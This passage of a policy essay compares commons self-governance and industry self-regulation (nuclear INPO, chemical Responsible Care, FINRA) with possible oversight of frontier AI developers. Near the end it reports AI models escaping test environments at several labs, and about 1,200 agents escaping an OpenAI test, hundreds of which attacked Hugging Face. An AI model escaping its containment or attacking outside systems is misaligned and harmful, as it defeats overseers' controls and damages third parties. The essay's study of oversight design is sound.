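The reviewers were Ostrom's colleagues, so their conclusion was not fully independent, but they drew on a far wider range of cases than she had. Field studies, however many there are, can show that the principles tend to accompany success, but not that they cause it. Villagers who already trust one another, for example, may find it easier both to set up a court and to look after their forest.

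### Talk and penalties in the laboratory

Experiments can separate these causes because the researcher decides which groups may talk and which may punish. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) examines whether people can keep an agreement with no outside authority to enforce it. Its title comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are only words.

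Groups of eight players received tokens to invest over a series of rounds. In one market, each token earned a fixed return of 5 units. In the other, the commons, each token earned 23 − 0.25X units, where X was the total number of tokens the group invested there, so every extra token reduced the return on all the others. The group would earn the most by investing 36 tokens in the commons. If each player considered only their own earnings, the group would invest 64 and get about 40% of the largest possible gain from the commons.

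In some versions the players could talk, either once or before every round. In others they could pay a fee to fine another player. The researchers imposed this system of fines on some groups and let others discuss and vote on whether to adopt it. The table gives approximate results for the version in which each player had 25 tokens a round.

| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
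|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – |
| Fine, under an imposed system, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and fine, under an imposed system | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, then vote for a system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who could neither talk to nor fine each other did even worse than theory predicts for selfish players. Talking helped a great deal even though nothing bound the players to what they said, so Hobbes was too pessimistic about agreements that no one enforces. But agreements made in a single conversation tended to weaken, and groups did better when they could keep talking.

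When players could fine one another without being able to talk, the fines reduced overuse, but players spent so much on punishment that they kept less than they would have without fines. With no agreed limit, players who were fined could not be sure what they had done wrong. Groups that talked and then chose their own fines did best, and they rarely needed to use the fines.

That last result is tentative, because only a handful of groups had the choice and the ones that voted for fines may have been more cooperative from the start. Groups that talked and then voted against fines achieved about 56%, much the same as groups that could talk once and had no such option. The stakes were also small, and players who cheated did not have to live beside the others afterwards. Still, the experiments support Ostrom's reading of the field cases, which is that penalties work best when they back an agreement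 the members have made themselves.

### The origin of polycentric governance

The idea of polycentric governance came from the study of cities. American metropolitan areas had many overlapping towns, counties and special districts, which reformers considered chaotic and recommended replacing with a single government for each area. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren challenged that view in "The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas". They argued that many independent authorities could work together coherently if they competed, made contracts with one another, and had somewhere to take their conflicts. Research was needed to find out whether they actually did so, since a map of their boundaries could not show it.

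Elinor Ostrom began her research on the commons by studying the underground water basins beneath Los Angeles. Each user had a reason to pump before the others did, and heavy pumping near the coast let seawater into the basins. The users first formed voluntary associations to discuss the problem. They then negotiated pumping limits, which the courts approved, and later created public districts to manage the water. Users of the West and Central basins learned from what their neighbours in Raymond Basin had already tried.

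Under these arrangements, the users still depended on government. State and federal agencies supplied much of the information about the basins, the courts gave the agreements legal force, and the state legislature passed the laws the new districts needed. But none of these authorities designed the whole system. By 1990 it had lasted 30 to 40 years.

In the Mojave Desert, northeast of Los Angeles, a similar effort failed. The region had 15 basins, some of them unconnected, but a single water agency tried to settle everyone's rights in one lawsuit, which began in 1966. Large and small users disagreed, as did supporters and opponents of development, and they had no voluntary association where they could work through their differences. The agency suspended the case in 1974, and in 1990 Ostrom reported that nobody had yet limited the pumping. The case shows that the same legal tools can fail when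 people use them on too large a scale, but it does not prove that starting small would have succeeded, because the Mojave was also much larger and more divided than the Los Angeles basins.

### What the successful groups had in common

The long-lasting communities also had favourable circumstances, which may explain part of what Ostrom attributed to their rules. Most importantly, their members suffered from their own overuse. Farmers who let a canal decay would lose their crops along with everyone else. Users who can escape the damage have less reason to accept limits. The city of Hawthorne, for example, pumped from a part of West Basin where it could expect to have water long after others ran out, so restrictions offered it little.

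Members could also see one another, because they lived side by side and met in many settings besides the canal or pasture. A reputation for honesty was therefore valuable, and news of a breach spread quickly. Members also expected to stay. Farmers who hoped to leave their land to their children had good reason to repair a dam or give up some water now for the sake of later harvests. Trawler crews from elsewhere had much less reason to limit their catch, because they could move on when the fish ran out.

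Finally, the members were roughly equal. Ostrom found no great differences in wealth, skills or ethnicity within the long-lasting farming communities she studied, so a new rule would affect most people in a similar way. Bodrum, by contrast, had six groups of fishers, from trawler operators to charter boat operators, and almost any limit on fishing would have favoured one group over another.

Equality did not always extend to voting rights. In Alicante, another long-lasting Spanish system, farmers needed 1.8 hectares of land to vote in the general assembly, although 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare. The Los Angeles basins are a bigger exception, because their users reached agreement despite being numerous, having conflicting interests and giving less weight to the distant future. Ostrom doubted that they could have agreed without help from the courts and public agencies. Favourable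 circumstances therefore make self-government easier, but outside support can make up for some that are missing.

Ostrom thought all of these circumstances mattered more than the number of members. However, her largest case had only about 15,000 users, all in one country. Most of her evidence concerns people who depended on a local resource for their living, so claims about associations of firms need separate evidence.

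## What happened when firms in other industries policed one another?

Firms in the same industry can share a reputation, so one company's accident can bring protests and new laws down on all of them. That danger led the owners of American nuclear plants to set up an oversight body after a reactor accident in 1979, and chemical manufacturers to start a safety programme ten years later. In finance, by contrast, the federal government has regulated stockbrokers since the 1930s largely through bodies that the brokers belong to. The nuclear body has the best reputation of the three, but the chemical programme has been measured best, and most of the results are discouraging.

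### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had concentrated on how plants operated and left their management to the owners. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the industry largely closed that gap itself by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it began setting up within weeks of the accident. No law required this. Plant owners fund INPO, which inspects every American nuclear plant.

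The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of what followed, describes the owners' position well. A second accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. The owners also had money at stake in one another's plants. As the blogger Devanney points out, they effectively insure each other under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on who pays for a nuclear accident. If the damage exceeded one owner's private insurance, the others would have to contribute.

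INPO sends a team to each plant every couple of years to watch the staff at work. Many of the inspectors have run reactors themselves. Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, thinks this experience makes them far better than government inspectors at finding problems. INPO then grades the plant on a five-point scale but does not publish the grade. The chief executives meet each year and learn privately how the plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about its problems and could suffer the consequences.

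Secrecy may make inspections more candid, because plant staff may speak more openly if their answers will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO grades its members honestly.

A poor inspection can cost a plant's owner money as well as embarrassment. INPO is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Much of that insurance comes from a mutual, a company that belongs to the plant owners it insures, and the mutual takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums.

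Insurance can weaken a firm's reason to prevent accidents, because a well-insured firm has less to lose from one. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's pressure on its customers outweighs this effect. Insurers can apply pressure by monitoring customers, charging risky ones more or refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, expects regulation by insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a firm's customers. A reactor accident fits that description, and the firms that own a mutual insurer have a strong reason to watch one another because they pay for each other's losses.

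INPO cannot close a plant, but it can alert the NRC, which can. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that by 2000 INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. A failing plant could therefore face private criticism, then a bad grade in front of its peers, higher insurance premiums and finally closure. These steps resemble the graduated sanctions in the villages Ostrom studied, except that INPO relies on others to impose the heaviest penalties.

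### How much credit does INPO deserve?

Rees considered INPO a surprising success and, according to King and Lenox, believed it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s than at the start of the 1980s. But other things changed over the same years. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set new requirements for crucial equipment and began to treat human performance as an essential part of safety. Operators gained experience, and owners had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. Because INPO covered every plant, researchers can't compare its members with similar plants outside it to estimate how much would have improved anyway.

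Rees attributed the success to more than peer pressure. He noted that the industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. He also called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because the threat of its intervention kept members compliant.

Critics at the time doubted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was actively regulating the industry. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a government watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency "has essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If he was right, the industry's own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), may deserve more of the credit than the NRC. His complaint also suggests that an agency can be a useful threat in extreme cases while doing too little day to day.

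POGO also quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. No American power reactor melted down in that time, which is encouraging, but by that forecast there was about an even chance of avoiding an accident even if nothing improved. Severe accidents are too rare for their absence to be strong evidence of improvement, and frontier AI developers will face the same difficulty if they ever claim that an oversight body has prevented a catastrophe.

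### Responsible Care and the chemical industry's reputation

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found most people did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded in October 1989 by launching a programme called Responsible Care. About 180 companies, which together produced most of the industry's output, had to adopt it to remain members.

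Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency plans, but did not set targets. The pollution code required a company to keep reducing its waste but let it decide how much and how. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

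Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so, partly because competition law often limits the penalties that rival companies may impose on each other.

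Supporters of Responsible Care had good reason to think that informal methods might be enough. Chief executives met regularly, so those with clean plants could put pressure on those without. The codes might gradually change what managers considered normal, and workshops could spread cheap ways of cutting waste. INPO relied on some of the same methods. Responsible Care was therefore a good test of what such methods can do without inspections or penalties.

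### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. Federal law required each facility to report its releases of toxic chemicals. The researchers added up releases of 246 of these chemicals, weighting each by toxicity so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

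A large factory usually pollutes more than a small one, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each branch of the industry in each year, King and Lenox therefore estimated the emissions they would expect from a facility with *s* employees:

expected emissions = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*²

The researchers chose the values of α, β₁ and β₂ that best fitted the facilities in that branch. A facility counted as dirty for its size and type if it released more than expected, and clean if it released less. They then averaged these scores across each firm's facilities, giving more weight to larger ones, and tracked how the averages changed from year to year.

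Members' scores improved more slowly than those of other firms. The difference was small (about a ninth of the usual variation in a firm's yearly change) but statistically significant. The pattern was similar for total emissions. Firms outside the programme cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, other things being equal, while members' cuts sped up by less than 2 points.

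King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, and by this method the difference between members and non-members was no longer significant. Few firms joined or left Responsible Care during the study, however, so the comparison rested on little data. The researchers were therefore cautious about claiming that the program had slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

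They also considered explanations more favourable to the programme. Members might have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look more polluting. Or Responsible Care might have drawn critics' attention to non-members, prompting improvement mainly among those firms. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years, so members could have improved more slowly than other firms and still have made progress.

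The biggest weakness was that firms chose whether to join. A firm that expected trouble cutting its pollution might have been more likely to join, and it would have improved slowly with or without the programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They also criticised the production figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate the size of some facilities. A factory whose output had fallen by 20% might report this as a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80.

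The researchers' method relied on whole firms, not single plants, joining Responsible Care. If local politics forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less, because it must do some of the work anyway. But New Jersey politics should not directly affect the company's plant in Louisiana. If pressure on a firm's other plants predicts whether the firm is a member, researchers can use that pressure to estimate how membership itself affects a plant's pollution. The method fails if what a company learns at one plant also helps it clean up the others, a possibility the researchers could test only indirectly.

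An early version of the analysis found that membership had no statistically significant effect on average, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction in pollution relative to workforce size to a 12% increase. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so that increase would offset almost four years of that decline.

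The size of the effect evidently depends on the sample and the method, so the 15.9% figure deserves little weight. But neither research team found that Responsible Care made its members cut pollution faster, which was one of its stated aims.

### Why a weak programme attracts weak performers

King and Lenox also found that large firms, well-known firms and firms that made mostly chemicals were more likely to join, which makes sense because the industry's reputation mattered most to them. But firms that polluted heavily for their size and type, and firms in dirtier branches of the industry, were also more likely to join.

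Suppose membership costs any firm $100,000 a year. A clean firm expects few complaints, so the programme's good name is worth only $50,000 to it, and it stays out. A dirty firm expects lawsuits and protests, so it joins, because being able to tell a court that it follows the industry's accepted practices is worth $500,000 to it. The programme therefore attracts dirty firms rather than clean ones, which economists call adverse selection.

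If the programme makes each dirty member spend $1 million on cleaner equipment or leave, a dirty firm will join only if it has other reasons to clean up. Membership then becomes better evidence that a firm is clean, so customers and regulators have more reason to value it, and clean firms have more reason to join. The penalty therefore affects which firms join as well as how members behave.

Joining can also make a firm less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Outsiders can't easily tell good members from bad ones when all display the same logo, so a poor performer faces less pressure than it would on its own. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding to these two problems. When self-regulation fails, much of the harm falls on the whole industry, so each firm has a reason to leave the effort to others.

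The data do not fit the theory perfectly. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join between 1991 and 1996 or that clean ones left to protect their reputations, both of which would have happened if adverse selection had kept getting worse. The many large and visible companies that wanted to repair the industry's image may have held the membership together.

The main reason for Responsible Care's poor results may be that repairing an image is a different task from reducing pollution. Unlike fishers, who soon have fewer fish if they catch too much, a chemical company that pollutes too much suffers mainly if people notice, so its trade association can protect members by changing public opinion instead of their behaviour. Responsible Care may have succeeded in protecting its members this way. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one chemical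 company's accident did to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and then shrank once the programme existed.

### Fewer accidents, though not less pollution

Responsible Care looks better on safety, the problem that prompted it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three. After adjusting for which firms chose to join, they estimated that membership prevented about 3 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%.

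This result needs even more caution than the pollution figures. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.6 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.1. The benefit appears only when a statistical model estimates how many accidents members would have had outside the programme, and even then it is significant only at the weak 10% level. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the benefit at 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate.

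The model also produced an impossible result. It implied that without Responsible Care, members would have had 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants but 6.7 of the kinds the codes were meant to prevent, even though the first figure should include the second. The programme may well have reduced accidents, but the estimates of how much are unreliable.

Accidents appeared to fall but pollution did not improve, even though the same companies had signed the same codes and the association's penalties were equally weak for both. In their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to the companies' own incentives. An explosion injures a company's workers and exposes it to lawsuits and higher insurance costs. Closer attention from managers can prevent some accidents fairly cheaply, and workers want to avoid them too. Cutting pollution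 often requires expensive equipment, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Several of the pollutants in the study were also unregulated.

Managers seem to respond better to peers who remind them of dangers to their own company than to peers who ask them to spend money protecting outsiders. This matters for frontier AI because the worst harms from a model would also fall mainly on outsiders.

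### Outside certification

By 2002 the industry itself was dissatisfied with Responsible Care. Progress had levelled off in some areas, and as the law caught up, the share of the programme's requirements that went beyond it had fallen from 87% at the outset to 25%, according to Quality Digest. Outsiders gave the programme little recognition, and some wanted independent oversight. After a heated debate among its members, the association decided to require third-party certification, and the requirement took effect in 2005.

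In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that said his and Lenox's research played a direct role in reforming the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said he remained sceptical of self-regulation's prospects but accepted that some strategies could solve its current problems.

Third-party certification then produced no measurable improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants before and after certification was introduced and found no clear effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data from 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the number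 or severity of accidents.

Outside checks may still be useful despite these findings. The certifiers examined whether companies followed the programme's technical standards, not whether they had reached any particular level of pollution. An auditor can confirm that a company has a sound procedure for setting targets even when the targets are low. The White House accord on AI has the same weakness.

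### FINRA's powers over brokers

Brokers cannot leave their self-regulatory body, FINRA, so easily. Membership is compulsory and extends to the individual representatives who work for brokerage firms. FINRA's rules govern at least one side of almost every securities transaction in the United States, so a firm that disliked them could resign only by giving up its business.

The rules cover how firms treat customers, supervise employees and keep records, as well as fraud and money laundering. FINRA uses its members' fees to pay staff to monitor and examine firms and investigate possible breaches. As Thomas explains, it can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or ban it permanently. Firms can appeal, ultimately to a federal court.

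The SEC supervises FINRA, has the final say on its rules, and can take a broker to court if FINRA does nothing. With that backing, FINRA has much greater powers than a trade association has. Congress has also protected FINRA from the competition law that held back the chemical companies.

### Two failures in finance

Formal powers did not prevent a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In the early 1990s American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In 1994 two economists reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. This kept the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices on those shares to at least 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 to the dealer, rather than as little as $125.

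The dealers kept that difference, and they belonged to the association that was supposed to police them. A dealer that offered better prices would have helped customers but reduced other dealers' profits. So peer pressure, which INPO used to improve safety, could work against the public here. The SEC responded by requiring more varied governing boards, with some seats reserved for the public.

Bernard Madoff's fraud was a different kind of failure, because the association's members had nothing to gain from it. Madoff ran a well-known brokerage firm and had chaired Nasdaq. For many years he also paid earlier investors with money from later ones, until the scheme collapsed in December 2008. Neither FINRA nor the SEC stopped him. A second overseer helps only if it investigates for itself or listens to people who have. FINRA later set up an office for whistleblowers, which was a sensible reform,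 although the SEC had received warnings about Madoff and failed to act on them properly.

Both reforms followed a scandal, which is a risky way to improve an oversight body when the harm may be irreversible. Other complaints remain unresolved. Critics say that FINRA is not open enough about its work and that it has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects. People FINRA investigates also have less protection against self-incrimination than they would if the government investigated them. The SEC struggles to keep track of the rule changes that the various bodies propose.

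Thomas notes that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with other designs and judged that the expertise, flexibility and lower cost of self-regulation outweigh the risk of capture. That judgement carries some weight because the SEC sees the system up close, but the SEC is not neutral, since without FINRA it would have to pay for thousands of examinations itself. Nobody can observe how the same brokers would have behaved under direct government regulation, or tell from a list of famous scandals how many others FINRA prevented or missed.

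### What went with success?

| | INPO | Responsible Care (before certification) | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Owners of American nuclear plants | About 180 chemical companies | More than 3,000 brokerage firms |
| **Can a firm stay out?** | In theory, but it could hardly get insurance | Yes, if it stays out of the trade association | Only if it does not trade securities |
| **Who checks?** | Visiting teams with experience of running plants | The company itself | FINRA's own staff |
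| **Heaviest penalty** | A report to the NRC, which can close the plant | Expulsion, not used by 2000 | A permanent ban |
| **Outside backing** | The NRC and a mutual insurer | No agency to enforce the codes | The SEC and the courts |
| **Results** | Experts credit it with making plants safer, but there is no comparison group | No faster cuts in pollution, but probably fewer accidents | Wide enforcement, some serious failures and no comparison group |

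INPO and FINRA both inspect their members, make it hard for firms to stay out, and are backed by an agency that can punish firms. Responsible Care had none of these features in its first decade, and its results on pollution were poor. After comparing it with INPO, King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to detect a breach and have no stake in overlooking it. A state agency could fill this role, but so could an independent certifier or a campaign group with access to good data.

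But stronger powers did not always mean better results. FINRA can ban a firm, while INPO relies on others for its heaviest penalties and still has the better reputation. One explanation is that every plant owner stood to lose from an accident at another plant, so each had a reason to want strict inspections. Nasdaq's dealers, however, all gained from wide price gaps and had little reason to report each other. If this is right, members can police behaviour that hurts the group, but outsiders are needed when the group profits at the public's expense.

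Results from Responsible Care alone give this explanation some support. The programme seems to have reduced accidents, which were expensive for members, but not pollution, much of whose harm fell on others. This contrast is more informative than a comparison between industries because it covers the same companies, trade association and period. But it depends on accident estimates that may be badly wrong.

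The three cases cannot establish which feature mattered. The nuclear industry had few firms, limited competition, shared insurance and a powerful regulator all at once, so its record cannot show which of these INPO needed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves researchers no non-members to compare with the members. The bodies that bind a whole industry are therefore the hardest to evaluate, and Responsible Care was easier to study partly because so many firms stayed out. All three cases are also famous American examples, and other industries might point to different features.

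## Where does the comparison between citizens and firms fail?

AI developers differ from the farmers and fishers in Ostrom's studies in at least seven ways. Most of the harm from a developer's mistake would fall on other people. Developers are few and unequal, they answer to shareholders, and they can leave an oversight body or never join it. They keep secrets from one another, and their worst mistakes could be too large for a mild first penalty. Farmers may also legally agree to take less water, but rival companies that agree to slow down may be forming an unlawful cartel.

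### Who bears the harm?

A simple model shows why it matters who gets hurt. Suppose an oversight body has *n* members and one of them breaks a safety rule, for example by skipping a test to release an AI model sooner. The breach earns that member *G*. It also adds expected harm *H*, which is the possible damage multiplied by its probability. A fraction *f* of the harm falls on the members, who share it equally, and the rest falls on outsiders. The body catches a breach with probability *p* and fines the member *S*.

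The member will obey if its expected fine and its own share of the harm add up to at least what it would gain:

*pS* + *fH*/*n* ≥ *G*

Let *G* = 300, *H* = 1,000, *n* = 5 and *p* = 0.25. If the members suffer all the harm, as farmers on a canal nearly do, a breach does the group 1,000 of harm and gains one member only 300. The group therefore wants a rule against it. The member that breaks the rule bears 200 of the harm itself, so the expected fine only has to cover the remaining 100 of its gain, and a fine of 400 is enough.

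Suppose the members bear only a fifth of the harm. A breach does 200 of harm to the group but still earns it 300, so the members are better off without the rule, although everyone else loses 800. The breaker's own share of the harm falls to 40, and the fine needed to deter it rises to 1,040. The body would have to impose a heavier penalty to enforce a rule its members do not want.

Competition between the members can reverse this. Suppose 250 of the 300 comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from other members. The breach then earns the group as a whole 50 and costs it 200, so the group wants the rule again.

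| | Group's gain from a breach | Harm to the group | Does the group want the rule? | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members bear all the harm | 300 | 1,000 | Yes | 400 |
| Members bear a fifth of the harm | 300 | 200 | No | 1,040 |
| Members bear a fifth, and 250 of the gain comes from other members | 50 | 200 | Yes | 1,040 |

The fine needed is the same in the last two rows because the breaker still gains 300, wherever the money comes from. Members' support for a rule does not make it easier to enforce.

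### Why developers might ask for rules

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The last row of the table shows how companies can benefit from asking for limits on their own business.

If one of the five developers breaks the rule while the others obey, it gains 300 and suffers 40 of the harm, so it is 260 better off. If all five break it, each gains 300, loses 250 to the others and suffers 200 of harm, which leaves it 150 worse off than if they had all obeyed. Each developer therefore has reason both to ask for a common rule and to break it afterwards.

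A request for restraint is therefore weak evidence about a company's motives, because a developer that cares about the public and one that only wants to escape an expensive race would both make it. The two would ask for different rules, though. A self-interested group would support limits on conduct that takes business from its own members, such as rushing out new models. It would have less reason to support limits on conduct that profits all of them at outsiders' expense, such as careless use of customers' private data.

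The same arithmetic fits an ordinary cartel. Suppose a price cut earns one company 300 and costs its rivals 350, because customers now pay less. The group loses 50, so it would welcome a rule against price cuts, even though customers benefit from them. A rule that all the rivals want therefore won't necessarily protect the public.

### Shared reputation and the model's limits

Developers share a reputation, so they may bear more of the harm than the model's low figure of 20%. If this raised the members' share to 35%, the group would bear 350 of the harm from a breach, and it would want the rule even if none of the gain came from rivals. The owners of American nuclear plants were in roughly this position after Three Mile Island.

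But the chemical industry's record suggests that a shared reputation works better against sudden, visible accidents than against harm that is slow or easy to hide.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that AI companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. In effect, he claims that a careless developer bears much more than an equal share of the harm, through lost customers and lawsuits. He may be right about faults that customers notice, but he is less convincing about catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. These incentives, however strong, did not prevent models from escaping their test environments at Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as all four companies confirmed in September.

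The model's numbers only illustrate how the incentives work, because nobody knows the true values of *G*, *H*, *f* or *p* for frontier AI. The model also treats a certain loss of 1,000 the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion, since the expected harm is 1,000 in both cases. It assumes that a developer estimates the harm correctly, but a developer that believes its AI is safe will see little reason to hold back. It also leaves out conscience, although some developers' leaders and staff seem to worry about harm to outsiders.

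The model also treats each breach as a single event between strangers. At Castellón, about 1,000 households shared the water, so a household that stole some would have borne only a tiny part of the harm. Under the model, deterring theft would require a fine larger than the value of the stolen water, but a few pennies were usually enough. Guards and neighbours watched closely, and a thief had to go on living among the people he had cheated. Developers have fewer such ties, though their executives and researchers know one another.

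### Few members, but unequal ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Each member of a small group receives a large share of the benefit, so it may pay for something everyone needs even if others contribute little. Members also notice when one of them stops contributing. The first effect appears in the model. When members bear all the harm, a fine of 400 deters a breach in a group of five, but a group of 500 needs a fine of 1,192.

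Olson's argument is the best reason to think a handful of developers could govern themselves more easily than a large village. But it concerns a group's ability to pursue its own interest, which may not be the public's. A few companies can also fix prices more easily than many can. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, a well-organised group could make matters worse.

Small numbers also create a problem when the group has to punish a member. In a village of hundreds, most people have little to gain from a neighbour's fine. If a group of five developers suspends one member's model, the other four will pick up some of its customers. Voting for suspension would therefore look self-serving, but if they are lenient, it might be because each expects the same favour later.

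The developers are not equals either, so the same limit would hurt some more than others. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that Amodei suggested companies might coordinate limits on computing power for training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A cap on computing power would most restrict the company with the most chips. A freeze on new models would protect the leader and do the most harm to the company about to overtake it. Farmers in Valencia share water in proportion to their land, but developers have no equally obvious way to divide the right to make progress.

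Another of Amodei's suggestions, that the companies agree on checkpoints, would reduce this problem. Any developer whose model showed a particular dangerous ability would have to pass set safety tests before going further. The leader would reach each checkpoint first, but its rivals would face the same tests when they caught up. Water users in Los Angeles managed to agree despite being unequal, although they needed help from the courts.

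Shareholders complicate any such agreement because a chief executive who delays a model gives up their income, whereas a farmer who accepts less water gives up his own. Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement, but American courts usually let directors judge what is good for their company in the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Commercial pressure is stronger than these legal duties, since investors can refuse to fund the next model.

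### Leaving, or never joining

A developer can leave a voluntary arrangement simply by deciding to, unlike a farmer, who cannot move his field to another canal. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Fladgate call this a first for a major model, after two years in which most leading developers had given such access. The institute is a government body, not a member-run one, but the case shows that even a company that wants stricter rules for the industry can easily withdraw from voluntary checks.

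The remedy is to make leaving difficult, as it is for American nuclear plants and brokers. Customers, insurers or the law could put similar pressure on AI developers, but none of them yet requires a developer to belong to an oversight body.

Companies that never join are a harder problem. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Many of the developers of these models are Chinese. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, a September report from Mozilla put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If the leading companies delayed their next models by six months and the others didn't, the others could catch up.

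Members also have less reason to support a rule when the gain from breaking it comes from outsiders. In the model's last case, the group wants the rule only if more than 100 of the breaker's gain of 250 comes from other members. If most of the gain came from non-members instead, breaking the rule would bring that money into the group, and the group would no longer want the rule.

A rule that binds only the leaders would still cover the most capable models while they were ahead. Even a few months could give software companies time to repair weaknesses a new model had found. Followers may also train on the answers of leading models, a practice called distillation, so slowing the leaders might slow them too. Neither point supports a long pause by the members alone.

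### Secrets between rivals

Valencia's farmers can see whether a neighbour's gate is open, but AI developers cannot see one another's training runs and have good commercial reasons to keep them private. Elon Musk has proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a more modest, binding agreement to look for weaknesses in each other's commercial models. Fladgate report that each company would use the other's models through an API, the kind of software connection that customers use, and promise not to keep the other's data.

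Such tests could find faults that a company had missed in its own products, but they would not cover the models that most need watching. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. A rival with access only to OpenAI's commercial models could not have tested it.

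Sharing more would create a legal problem as well as a commercial one, because a cartel could use the training and release plans that rivals would exchange. An independent inspector can avoid both problems. Anthropic has committed to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-level access to a developer. Amodei compares them with the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Holland & Knight point out that using embedded evaluators does not require competitors to coordinate. Trade secrets therefore prevent developers from monitoring each other as farmers do, but they do not rule out monitoring by outsiders.

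### Mistakes too large for a mild first penalty

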